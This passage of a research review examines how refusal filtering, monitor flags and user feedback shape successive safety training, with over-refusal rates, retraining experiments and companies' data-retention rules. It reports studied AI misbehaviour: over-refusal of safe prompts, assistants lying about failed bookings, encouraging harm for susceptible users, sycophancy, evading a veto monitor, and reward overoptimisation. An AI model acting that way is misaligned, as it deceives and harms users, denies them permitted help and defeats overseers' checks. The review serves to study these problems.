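The researchers began with 40,293 harmful prompts. For each one, they instructed Qwen to refuse, generated a single response, and used WildGuard to classify whether it was a refusal. If it was not, they discarded both the response and the prompt. This removed 8,009 prompts (19.88%), and someone who saw only the finished training set could not tell that they had existed. When the researchers instead retried each failure with new samples and stronger instructions, only 79 prompts (0.20%) still lacked an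 accepted refusal. Another repair, which they call grafting, pairs a failed prompt with a general refusal taken from another prompt.

The lost prompts are unlikely to resemble the rest, because Qwen presumably answered most of them even when told to refuse. It can learn most from these prompts. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by sorting harmful prompts into "easy" ones, which a model already refused, and "hard" ones, which it answered. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal and trained three models on each group. All three gave fewer harmful answers after training on the hard prompts.

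Zhang and colleagues call their full method "missingness-aware", by which they mean missing safe behaviour rather than missing labels. It picks examples where the dataset's refusal differs most from the model's own response. In one comparison with Llama 3 8B, this lowered the average rate of harmful answers to 3.2%, against 6.7% when they chose examples only by the strength of the dataset's refusal. Their larger headline improvement, from 59% to 14%, is over a random sample of the same dataset. That comparison is less fair because the dataset also contains harmful answers, and their method chose only refusals.

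There is good reason to think that dropping hard prompts weakens refusal training, but López-Ávila and colleagues did not establish this in their own experiment. They also decline to rank the strategies by final performance.

WildGuard's errors on responses with misplaced refusals could also cause a problem in the data that the filter keeps. In Feng and colleagues' test, at least one of the inserted refusals changed WildGuard's classification from compliant to refusal for 52% of the harmful responses. A response in which Qwen refused and then answered anyway could therefore pass the filter and become an example of how to refuse.

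### From 2% to 74% of safe prompts refused

Recovering the lost prompts did not prevent over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues measured it with XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous. The original Qwen refused 2% of these, but after training on the nearly complete set of political refusals, it refused 74%. It also refused 85% of harmful political prompts, up from 9%, and its average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.14%. This was the best version the researchers produced if judged only by its unsafe responses.

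The training set for that version contained no examples of questions that Qwen should answer. Over-refusal was much lower when the researchers added about 5,000 ordinary answers, and lower still when Qwen had written those answers. The model trained on single-attempt refusals wrongly refused 15.2% of the safe prompts when the answers came from an existing dataset, but 5.2% when Qwen had written them and WildGuard had classified them as non-refusals. In the version with grafted refusals, switching to Qwen's answers lowered the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%.

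The comparison is reasonably well matched because the two sets of answers share 4,953 prompts. However, the researchers changed the source of the answers and added WildGuard's check at the same time, so the separate effect of each is unknown. They also found that changing the random seed could shift over-refusal on XSTest by as much as 8 points. The 10-point improvement in the first case is only slightly larger than that, so the 21-point improvement in the second is more convincing.

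The researchers also wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one benign. In one pair, the benign prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for an argument that its conduct was malicious. They added 4,986 benign prompts of this kind, with answers, to the single-attempt refusal data and tested the result on 1,539 other pairs.

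| | Without benign prompts from pairs | With them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign prompts refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful prompts refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The model correctly answered 443 more benign prompts and wrongly answered 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm those 64 answers would do. Both versions used the same harmful training data, but the second had more data in total. A similar comparison with a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a similar result.

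Examples close to the boundary in one subject helped the model locate the boundary only in that subject, though. In that later comparison, adding benign prompts from pairs left Qwen's over-refusal on XSTest unchanged at 13.2%.

The researchers also used WildGuard to classify responses as refusals, both in these tests and when building the training data, so its errors could affect both. Those errors are very unlikely to explain a rise from 2% to 74%, but small differences are less reliable.

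### How many refusals, and in what form

A small share of refusals in the training data can cause this problem. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, refusals spilled over to harmless-sounding prompts when only 1,000 of 21,000 training examples, about 5%, were refusals. As training continued, models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless-sounding prompts. The paper attributes this to how training changes a model's parameters. A step that makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt also raises the chance that it refuses another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two refusals depend on those parameters. By this measure, harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them were very similar throughout training.

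The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) split each refusal into a stock sentence declining the request and an explanation of what was wrong with it. They trained four models on one part, the other, or both. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

| Safety examples | Stock sentence only | Explanation only | Both |
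|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 | 54% | 35% | 60% |
| 512 | 68% | 29% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 75% | 33% | 64% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 34% | 66% |

When refusals contained only the stock sentence, training on eight times as many examples raised wrongful refusals from 54% to 82%. The extra examples could add little safety, since the model already complied with at most 3% of the prompts in either test of harmful requests. Explanations led to far fewer wrongful refusals, and for Llama the number of examples made little difference. In the other three models, wrongful refusals rose by 9 to 15 points even with explanations alone.

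These rates are high partly because Kim and Kim counted an answer to a harmless prompt as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer. If the 1,024 ordinary examples from the main experiment stayed fixed, safety examples grew from 20% to 67% of the training data, so their share may have affected the rates as much as their number did.

Training on explanations made Llama slightly less safe. With 256 examples, it complied with 6% of the harmful prompts in one of the two tests, compared with 2% when trained on the stock sentence. But explanations that named the requested action cut wrongful refusals further, from 35% to 25%. A company that trained on the bare logged refusals described earlier would be using the form that gets worse fastest as examples are added.

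Kim and Kim also ran a controlled experiment of a kind that is missing for guard models. They paired all 256 harmful prompts with an explanation and added the stock sentence only when the prompt contained a particular word, such as "steal", which applied to about 51 examples. Llama then answered 52% of harmless prompts containing "steal", down from 64%. In the other three models, the rate fell by 26 to 28 points. It fell less, or not at all, when the stock sentence had accompanied a different word. There were only 50 test prompts per word, but the pattern held across all four models. A few dozen refusals that share a word can therefore make a model less likely to answer harmless prompts containing that word, as in the earlier example of the assistant and "poison".

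These studies measure selection in a dataset or the effect of one round of training, and none used a trained model to produce the data for its successor. López-Ávila and colleagues' method suggests how the effect might carry over from one model to the next. They also wrote 12,175 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, as further examples of questions to answer. Filtering removed 220 of them: 157 that WildGuard classified as harmful and 63 for which Qwen's response failed the compliance check. The removed prompts include those most likely to reveal over-refusal, but they are under 2% of the total. If the version of Qwen that refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts had written the responses, the compliance check would probably have removed far more, leaving its successor with fewer examples of questions to answer. Finding out whether such losses grow requires repeating the cycle.

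## Experiments that retrain language models in rounds

Researchers have repeated the cycle of deployment and retraining in several simplified forms. Refusals do not determine the next training set in any of these experiments, but the results show what makes other errors grow or shrink from round to round.

### When a model's outputs become labels

The simplest loop adds a model's outputs to its own training data without checking them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) illustrates this with photographs of health workers, two-thirds labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor". If nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two jobs, the most accurate classifier labels everyone a nurse. Doubling the dataset with new pictures labelled by this classifier raises the share labelled "nurse" from 67% to 83%. A model that picks labels at random, in the proportions it learned, would leave the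 share at 67%.

Their theory limits how far such a bias can grow. Suppose a model's predictions differ from its training data by at most δ on some measure, such as the share of people it labels as women, and δ does not increase as the dataset grows. If each round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with the model's own, the model's bias relative to the human labels never exceeds

δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

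That is 2δ if people label half of the new examples, and 5δ if they label a fifth.

In one experiment this bound ruled nothing out. The pictures showed activities in which women appeared more often than men, and 70% of the human labels were "female", but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 95% of the time when half of the new labels came from the model, and 97% when 80% did. Another image classifier started with a much smaller error and changed less. Half of its pictures showed dogs, and the share it labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. Its accuracy improved by about 2% because it had more data, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

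Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences, and retrained it with new data that was four-fifths its own text. With beam search, which seeks the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks in a completion (a sign of repetitive writing) rose from 2.5 to 5.7. With random sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Something similar could happen with refusals if, for example, an assistant refuses a borderline question on 60% of attempts. Training on one random attempt per request would roughly preserve that rate. If the developer always kept the more common response instead, the assistant would learn to refuse every time.

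### When only successful outputs return

People rarely publish everything a model writes for them, so *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who share only the outputs that work. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B, a small language model, 1,000 tasks in each of three areas: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A program checked every answer. They then trained each new generation of the model on the shortest valid plan that any earlier generation had found for each task.

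After five generations, the model solved 196% more block tasks, 401% more rover tasks and 196% more Sokoban puzzles. Much of this improvement came from the check. On the block tasks, the number solved rose from 52 to 154 with the check but only to 79 without it, even though the last generation trained on 356 answers with the check and 4,017 without it.

The researchers tested each generation on the same tasks that had supplied its training data, so it may have remembered some old solutions. But memory can't explain the tasks it solved for the first time. Later generations also found many block-stacking plans of up to 35 steps, whereas most of the original model's plans had at most 20.

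Corrêa and colleagues prove that the check acts as a reward, although nobody wrote a reward function. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, the parameters move in the direction

(1/*N*) Σ *R*ᵢ ∇log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

Here π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives output *y*ᵢ to prompt *x*ᵢ, ∇ denotes the direction in parameter space that raises its logarithm fastest, and *R*ᵢ is the reward. Let *R*ᵢ be 1 for outputs that enter the next training set and 0 for the others. The discarded outputs then vanish from the sum. If *N*₊ outputs remain, the expression equals

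(*N*₊/*N*) × [ (1/*N*₊) Σ ∇log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) ], summing over the kept outputs.

The part in square brackets is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on the kept outputs moves the parameters, and the factor in front changes only the size of the step. (Outputs from older generations need extra weights, because the current model would produce them at different rates.)

The researchers see a safety risk in this result because users' choices about what to share become a reward that the developer did not design and can't easily inspect. This reward may favour outputs that safety training discourages, and any bias in the selection may accumulate over generations. The same algebra applies to a company that trains on every conversation its monitor did not flag. The company rewards its model for avoiding flags, whether by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses.

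### When users come to prefer what they see

The planning program applied the same standard in every round, but users' standards may change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs, the chosen outputs help train the next model, and users' tastes drift towards what that model produces.

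The first update rule describes the model. Let λ be the synthetic share of the training set, as in Hardt's mixture of fresh and model-generated text, and let *p*ᵣ be the distribution of the reference data. The share of output *x* in the next model is

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = (1 − λ)*p*ᵣ(*x*) + λ*p*ₜ(*x*)*H*ₜ(*x*).

The new element is *H*ₜ(*x*), the factor by which users' choices multiply the share of *x*. It depends on the appeal of *x*, *r*ₜ(*x*), which measures how well the output's features match the users' preference vector *w*ₜ. If users choose among very many candidates, *H*ₜ(*x*) is e^(τ*r*ₜ(*x*)) divided by the average of that quantity over the model's current outputs. A larger τ means users choose more selectively.

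The second rule describes the users:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *a*)*w*ₜ + *a* × (average features of the new model's outputs),

where *a* is the speed at which tastes adapt. (The paper writes η for λ and β for *a*, and also limits the length of *w* to 1.)

Suppose a model produces two unrelated kinds of output, A and B, and 55% of its outputs are A. Users' tastes also favour A, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Let τ be 5 and *a* be 0.01. With no reference data, users' choices multiply the odds of A by e^(5 × 0.1), or about 1.65, in the first round. The share of A rises from 55% to 67%, then to 77%, 85%, 91% and 95%. If nine-tenths of each training set is instead reference data split equally between A and B, the share of A falls to 52% in the first round and then slowly approaches 50%.

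Wei and colleagues prove general versions of both outcomes. Without reference data, every possible output has a stable state in which the model produces only that output and users prefer it to all others. An output that starts far enough ahead takes over. With enough reference data, there is only one stable state, and the system reaches it from any starting point.

The conditions in these proofs are much stricter than the examples suggest. For unrelated kinds of output, the first proof requires the leader to make up more than 87.5% of the model's output already. The second requires

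λ(*L*ₚ + 2*L*_w) < 1, with *L*ₚ = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and *L*_w = 2τe^(4τ).

At τ = 5, the synthetic share would have to be below one part in ten billion. The researchers acknowledge that these are worst-case constants, so the experiments are a better guide to practical values.

Wei and colleagues used a generator of small images in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. Each round, it produced 10,000 images, a formula simulating users selected 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on a mixture of selected and real images. With no real images and an initial preference for airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats made cats dominate instead. When 90% of the training images were real and evenly divided among the classes, the output stayed close to even with either initial preference. The researchers report that tests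 in which GPT-2 generated news text on four topics also supported the theory.

The main image experiments test selection better than they test changing tastes, because with *a* = 0.01, users' original preference vector still has a weight of 82% after 20 rounds. The researchers found that faster or slower adaptation did not prevent one class from taking over.

Developers can use less reference data if they choose it carefully. In another test, the goal was to keep each of four expensive classes above 8% of the output. An even mixture of real images failed when it made up 50% of the training set but succeeded at 80%, which cost 65,600 units per round. A mixture designed for this goal succeeded at 33% and cost 44,043 units per round. For an assistant, the expensive class might be borderline requests with expert answers, provided that the assistant did not influence which requests the experts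 received.

### Retraining the reward model

In RLHF, people's choices affect the assistant through a reward model. The assistant may learn to exploit that model's mistakes, so that its scores keep rising while its replies get worse, a problem called *overoptimisation*. The usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the current assistant's replies and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this remedy over four rounds.

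A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, and the researchers treated its judgements as correct. The assistant had 410 million parameters, and the reward models that trained it had 70 million or 160 million. Each round began with labelled pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions and ended with 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers ran eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

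Repeated rounds of training improved the assistants' true scores. In the first round, assistants that moved far from their starting point ended with negative scores. By the fourth round, scores at the same distance were positive when each round restarted from the original assistant. But the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. By the fourth round, this gave the reward model about four times as much data as using only the latest comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage to the extra data, which earlier research had found to reduce overoptimisation. A dataset drawn from all the rounds but no larger than the latest one did only slightly better than the latest data alone, which supports this explanation. Old comparisons also stayed correct because the simulated labeller's preferences never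 changed, whereas real users' preferences might.

Combining the reward models from different rounds was less useful. Averaging their scores or parameters did not clearly beat using only the newest model. With the larger reward models, though, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results from keeping all the data.

Whether an assistant could recover from early mistakes depended on the version used to start each round. Starting from the original assistant, before any reinforcement learning, was safest. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's assistant, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its replies had also become less varied. Starting from a blend of earlier versions led to steady improvement on average, but the runs with the worst early overoptimisation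 did not recover. Correcting the reward model may therefore not repair an assistant that no longer produces the replies the corrected model would reward. The same problem would arise with an assistant that never answers a certain kind of request.

Wolf and colleagues cite Perdomo and colleagues as an example of repeated training to resolve feedback loops from deployment. The two settings are only partly alike. The assistant determines which replies the labeller compares, so the reward model's data depend on the deployed model, as a distribution map describes. But the instructions and the labeller's preferences stay fixed, and every pair receives a label.

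Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are less optimistic about retraining. They argue that an assistant can exploit the reward model's blind spots and then supply data that reinforce them. Standard training considers only how a reply scores now. A far-sighted method would also consider how the reply will change the reward model. In a simplified form, this adds a correction proportional to

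−(*r* − *U*) × ‖∇*r*‖²,

where *r* is the reply's current score, *U* is its true value, and ‖∇*r*‖² measures how easily training on the reply would change its score. The correction penalises overrated replies and favours underrated ones.

The researchers tested it on Llama 3.2 1B over 500 small rounds, with a fixed copy of the same model as the labeller. Another model compared the results on 817 questions. The version with the correction beat standard training in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. However, this version calculated the correction from the labeller's preferences, which a developer would not normally have for every candidate reply. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model won 55%, with 374 ties.

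These results show that the correction helps, but they don't show that the standard assistant collapsed. In the smaller simulations where collapse did occur, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values. Gauthier and colleagues trained only the final part of their language reward model, while Wolf and colleagues retrained a full reward model each round. Differences like this may explain why one team's results were more worrying than the other's.

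### Training on users' approval

Users' ratings are cheaper than paid comparisons, but an assistant can influence the person who rates it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this danger with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, Llama 3 8B talked to the users, received positive or negative ratings, and was trained on the most strongly rated conversations.

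In one setting, the assistant learned to tell users that it had booked their trip when its booking tool had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted support for such plans. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this behaviour, the assistant learned to recognise them from background information and behaved properly with the others.

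Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent this in the therapy setting, even when it made up to 75% of the training set. It did improve the assistant's results on standard safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

The researchers also had a separate model veto harmful conversations before each round of training. This is the closest experiment so far to one in which flags determine the next round's data. The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of the trip, which the veto model was less likely to catch. In the therapy setting, the veto model removed much of the harmful material, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. Both failures fit Corrêa and colleagues' account, because the combined reward went to conversations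 that pleased the user and were not vetoed.

An assistant can target susceptible users only if it can identify them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it can't. Simulated users talked about personal problems, and their emotional reactions served as the reward. Some privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50% and trained Qwen2.5 7B for 100 steps on each mixture.

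They then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, and readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model told 34% of these posters that they were not in the wrong. For every 10 percentage points of approval-seeking users in training, that rate rose by 3 to 4 points, depending on which model judged the replies. It did not rise when training included no such users.

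Asking for honesty barely helped. Across the models trained with 24.6% or 50% approval-seekers, the endorsement rate for at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. The models could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not, but they had become more willing to endorse both.

When the researchers stated users' wishes during training, the result was similar to that of Williams and colleagues. The model told at least 96% of approval-seekers that they were not in the wrong and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. Hiding users' wishes therefore spread the effect to all users instead of preventing it. Scores on standard sycophancy tests barely changed, as in the 2024 experiments.

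Evidence from real users is scarcer, apart from the sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used heart reactions to Meta's chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and counted every message without one as a negative example, much as the medical datasets described earlier count untested patients as healthy. The predictions were still useful for comparing models. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave in live tests.

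Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe. In a live trial that assigned users at random, giving hearts a small weight in training raised them by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised them by 28%. Both versions scored lower on safety and helpfulness. Too much emphasis on hearts also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

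The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom reacted to them with a heart. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier reduced this bias only slightly, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it. Training on users' approval can thus push a successor towards answering requests it should refuse, whereas copying logged refusals would push it towards refusing too often.

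GPT-4 labelled 12% of the conversations in one public collection of ChatGPT conversations as showing user dissatisfaction, and 5% as showing satisfaction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used these labels in *DRIFT*. They paired each reply that a user had disliked with a new reply from the model they were training, and trained the model to prefer the new one.

After two rounds of DRIFT, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test based on real users' requests. With a rival method, which treated replies that users had liked as better than the model's own, the score fell to 42.9 after one round and 37.9 after two. On another test, the 14-billion-parameter version's win rate rose from 37% to 49% in the first round of DRIFT but fell to 45% in the second. DRIFT assumes that each new reply is better than the old one. The users had also complained about ChatGPT, not Qwen, so their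 complaints could not reveal new faults in Qwen.

### How close the experiments come to a real assistant

| Study | Source of judgements | Repetition | Main difference from a deployed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and Hashimoto | None for model outputs | 12 to 90 rounds | Nobody selects among the outputs |
| Corrêa and colleagues | A program | 5 generations | Every answer gets an exact check |
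| Wei and colleagues | A formula for users' tastes | 20 rounds | All users share one set of tastes |
| Wolf and colleagues | A large reward model | 4 rounds | The labeller judges every pair and never changes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | A fixed language model | 500 small rounds | The labeller never changes |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Several rounds | The researchers chose situations that invite manipulation |
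| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated users | 100 training steps | Users come from 500 fixed profiles |
| Han and colleagues | Real users | One round, then a live test | No later model learns from reactions to the new one |
| Wang and colleagues | Real users of ChatGPT | 2 rounds | The users never talked to the trained model |

Han and colleagues come closest to real use because they observed how people responded to the new model, but they stopped after one round. Williams and colleagues retrained their model over repeated rounds, but only with simulated users. In all of these experiments, refusals in one round have no effect on which requests arrive in the next.

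Two safety-training methods address refusals more directly. In *STAR-S* (2026), a model writes replies along with reasoning about safety rules. A moderation model keeps only refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these examples, and the resulting model writes the examples for the next round. This repeats the kind of filtering that López-Ávila and colleagues examined, but without deployment and with the same prompts each round, so a prompt that yields no usable reply in one round can still yield one later.

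*Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a method that selects attacks that succeeded against the current model and trains on them. It accepts an update only if safety improves and the model still answers nearly as many harmless requests as the first version did. Comparing every update with the first version prevents small increases in over-refusal from adding up. If each update could instead lose 2 percentage points relative to the previous one, ten updates could lose 20 points without breaking the rule.

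No published experiment has used an assistant's refusals or a monitor's flags to determine the next round's safety data, retrained the assistant on the result, and measured over-refusal across repeated rounds. Such a test could start with two copies of the same assistant. One would be retrained only on its own log, while the other would also receive reviewed answers to a random sample of the requests it refused. Researchers would measure over-refusal in both copies on a fixed set of harmless requests after every round. If it grew only in the first copy, the lack of answers to refused requests would be the likely cause. Repeating the comparison with users who reword their requests or leave after a refusal would show how much performative feedback adds to the effect.

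## Observations of chat assistants in public use

AI companies do not publish the logs they retrain on, but they publish rules about which conversations they may keep and train on. These rules make the data selective before any engineer looks at it.

### Which conversations companies keep

Anthropic lets users of its consumer products decide whether their conversations may train its models, with two main exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user rates a reply, the company receives the whole conversation and may train on it. If an automated system flags a conversation for safety review, Anthropic may also use it to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* notes that both exceptions apply even to users who have opted out. Until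 autumn 2025, users had to opt in before Anthropic could train on their ordinary conversations.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company also trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, with the same exception for ratings. The article does not mention flagged conversations. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to keep banned content even after the user deletes it.

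The table combines these rules with the storage periods in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Updates to our consumer terms*.

| Conversation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| User allows training | May train models; up to 5 years in de-identified form | May train models; stored until the user deletes it |
| User has opted out | 30-day retention; no training unless flagged or rated | No training unless rated |
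| Flagged or banned | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7; may train safety models | Banned content may stay longer, with no stated limit |
| Rated | 5 years; may train models | Whole conversation may train models |
| Incognito or temporary | Does not help to improve models | Up to 30 days; does not train models |

In the earlier example, a monitor flagged 150 of 10,000 conversations and missed 40 harmful ones. If another 10,000 just like them came from users who opted out, Anthropic's rules would, ratings aside, let it train a safety classifier on all of the first group but only on the 150 flagged conversations from the second. Flagged conversations would then make up 3.0% of the data instead of the true 1.5%. An engineer could correct that percentage by leaving out the second group, but the 40 harmful conversations that the monitor missed there would still be unavailable.

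Storage limits filter the data further. Anthropic may keep a classifier's score for five years after deleting the conversation, when nobody can check whether the score was right. If a user deletes an unflagged conversation, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days. Someone who obtained dangerous help without being flagged has an obvious reason to delete the conversation.

Google (2025) stated that Gemini conversations read by human reviewers stayed on its systems for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity. If the user had turned the activity setting off, conversations stayed with the account for up to 72 hours. So where users deleted their history, the old conversations that survived were the ones reviewers had read. Google (2026) has since updated its Gemini privacy pages, and these periods may have changed.

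Human judgements are selective at OpenAI too. It allows staff and contractors to read consumer conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Opting out removes only the last reason. An ordinary conversation should therefore get no human label if the user has opted out and never complains.

Business customers' conversations are mostly missing from the training data, because OpenAI doesn't train on them by default and Anthropic promises not to without permission. If the nurse's hospital gives its staff a business account, her question about paracetamol will probably never reach a training set. People with consumer accounts will still ask the same question, but a smaller share of them will be health workers.

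Some business customers also have agreements under which the company stores none of their prompts or replies. OpenAI's *Your data* allows an exception where the company needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and people may review it. Because the agreement prevents the company from storing the rest, reviewers could measure the classifier's precision for these customers but not its recall, which is a form of verification bias. Under another arrangement, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests as well as the flagged ones. If the sample is random, it could reveal missed violations, but the review is automated and may miss the same violations as the first classifier.

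Anthropic tried to keep more data by making 30-day storage compulsory for Fable 5. It argued that it could detect sophisticated misuse only by comparing many requests. Companies in regulated industries objected, and Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic agreed to drop the requirement in September 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement for later that autumn, under which the monitoring data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Customers can also decide who reviews flagged activity, so the resulting labels may never reach Anthropic.

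### Tests made from an old model's failures

Developers also use production conversations to test new models. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI warned that its set of difficult conversations does not represent ordinary traffic. This warning applies to comparisons between models as well as to error rates.

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations. An assistant can reply differently to the same request, so each conversation has some chance of a bad reply. Suppose the chance is 1% in 9,000 conversations and 30% in the other 1,000. The assistant then gives about 90 + 300 = 390 bad replies, an overall rate of 3.9%. The developer turns those 390 conversations into a test.

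If the same assistant answers the 390 requests again, it will give about 0.9 + 90 = 91 bad replies, or 23%. A successor identical to the old model would therefore seem to have fixed three-quarters of its failures. This is *regression to the mean*. Some of the original failures were bad luck, and bad luck doesn't usually repeat. In general, if *p* is the chance of a bad reply in each conversation, the expected failure rate on a second attempt is

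E[*p*²] / E[*p*].

When a test is built from conversations in which a model failed, the model's failure rate on that test is 100% only if it always fails on the same requests. Grading mistakes also lower the rate, since some conversations are in the test only because a reviewer or classifier misjudged a good reply.

Running the old model again on the same requests removes this illusion, since both models then get a fresh attempt. But the comparison can still unfairly favour the new model. Suppose the old model always mishandles questions about medicines, the new one always mishandles questions about explosives, and each subject makes up 2% of traffic. The two models are equally reliable overall, but a test built from the old model's failures contains only questions about medicines, so the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%.

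A test built from an earlier model's failures is useful for checking whether a known fault has gone away. To find out whether a model has improved overall, a developer also needs a random sample of conversations, or at least a second set chosen from the new model's failures. If developers rebuild the test from the latest model's failures at every release, they can't compare scores across releases, because the questions change each time. The test can also only contain failures that someone noticed, which probably leaves out many wrongful refusals.

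### Habits that outlast a conversation

The theory of retraining usually assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use. This assumption is wrong if users keep habits they learned from an earlier model.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked for such habits in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a free website between April 2023 and May 2024. WildChat also supplied examples for the guard datasets described earlier. The researchers studied the first message in each of 139,535 conversations from 7,955 users and separated what people asked for from how they worded it. For example, in "Please write a Python program", writing the program is the task and "Please" is part of the wording.

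Users kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new wordings. In curves fitted to data from 2,032 long-term users, a user had brought about 14 kinds of task by the twentieth conversation but had used only three or four kinds of wording, most of them within about the first five conversations. Shuffling the order of each user's conversations removed the gradual narrowing, so it was not caused by having more messages to compare. Different users settled on different wordings, with no sign that they were all discovering the same good one.

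Early wording also predicted later wording. Users who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This establishes that wording is stable, but not that the first few conversations caused that stability, because some people may simply be polite. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a regression that gives each user a separate baseline. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is also a fixed fact about that user. A person who is always polite would write it both early and late, and the regression would attribute the later use to the early messages.

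The researchers then examined 246 users who had more than three conversations with GPT-3.5 and more than three with GPT-4. The differences in wording among each person's last few GPT-3.5 conversations (up to five) were mostly near zero on the researchers' scale. The differences between those conversations and the person's first few with GPT-4 centred between 0.1 and 0.2, similar to the differences among a new user's first attempts (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶).

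Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration, which goes slightly beyond what they measured. Someone who used one fixed wording with GPT-3.5 and a different fixed wording with GPT-4 would score high on the second measure despite exploring very little. Slow drift would also raise the second measure, because it compares conversations that are further apart. A conversation from a person's last five with GPT-3.5 and one from their first five with GPT-4 are on average five places apart, while any two of the last five with GPT-3.5 are on average two apart. Measuring the variety among the first GPT-4 conversations alone would test exploration better.

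People may also have used GPT-4 for different tasks than GPT-3.5. The same study found that users word requests differently depending on the task, most of all when they want emotional support. The 246 users chose to try GPT-4, so they may be more adventurous than those who stayed with GPT-3.5.

Still, there is good evidence that users' behaviour is stable until they switch models and changes to some extent when they do. The first weeks of data from a new model may therefore misrepresent how people will eventually use it. The effects of relaxing a refusal rule may also take time to appear in the logs, because users may keep avoiding words that led the old model to refuse.

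### Whether updates narrow what people talk about

Beliefs could change as well as wording. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that assistants learn beliefs from users and repeat them to other users, who mistake them for independent confirmation. In their account, people count the same evidence again in each round and become confident in something false.

In their mathematical model, one assistant talks to *N* − 1 users. It gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the assistant's belief a weight λ₂. Beliefs converge on the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1 and lock in to a false value if it is above 1. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so having millions of users would not necessarily push the product above 1. They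 also used a language model to simulate 100 people, who converged on an extreme view on all four topics tested.

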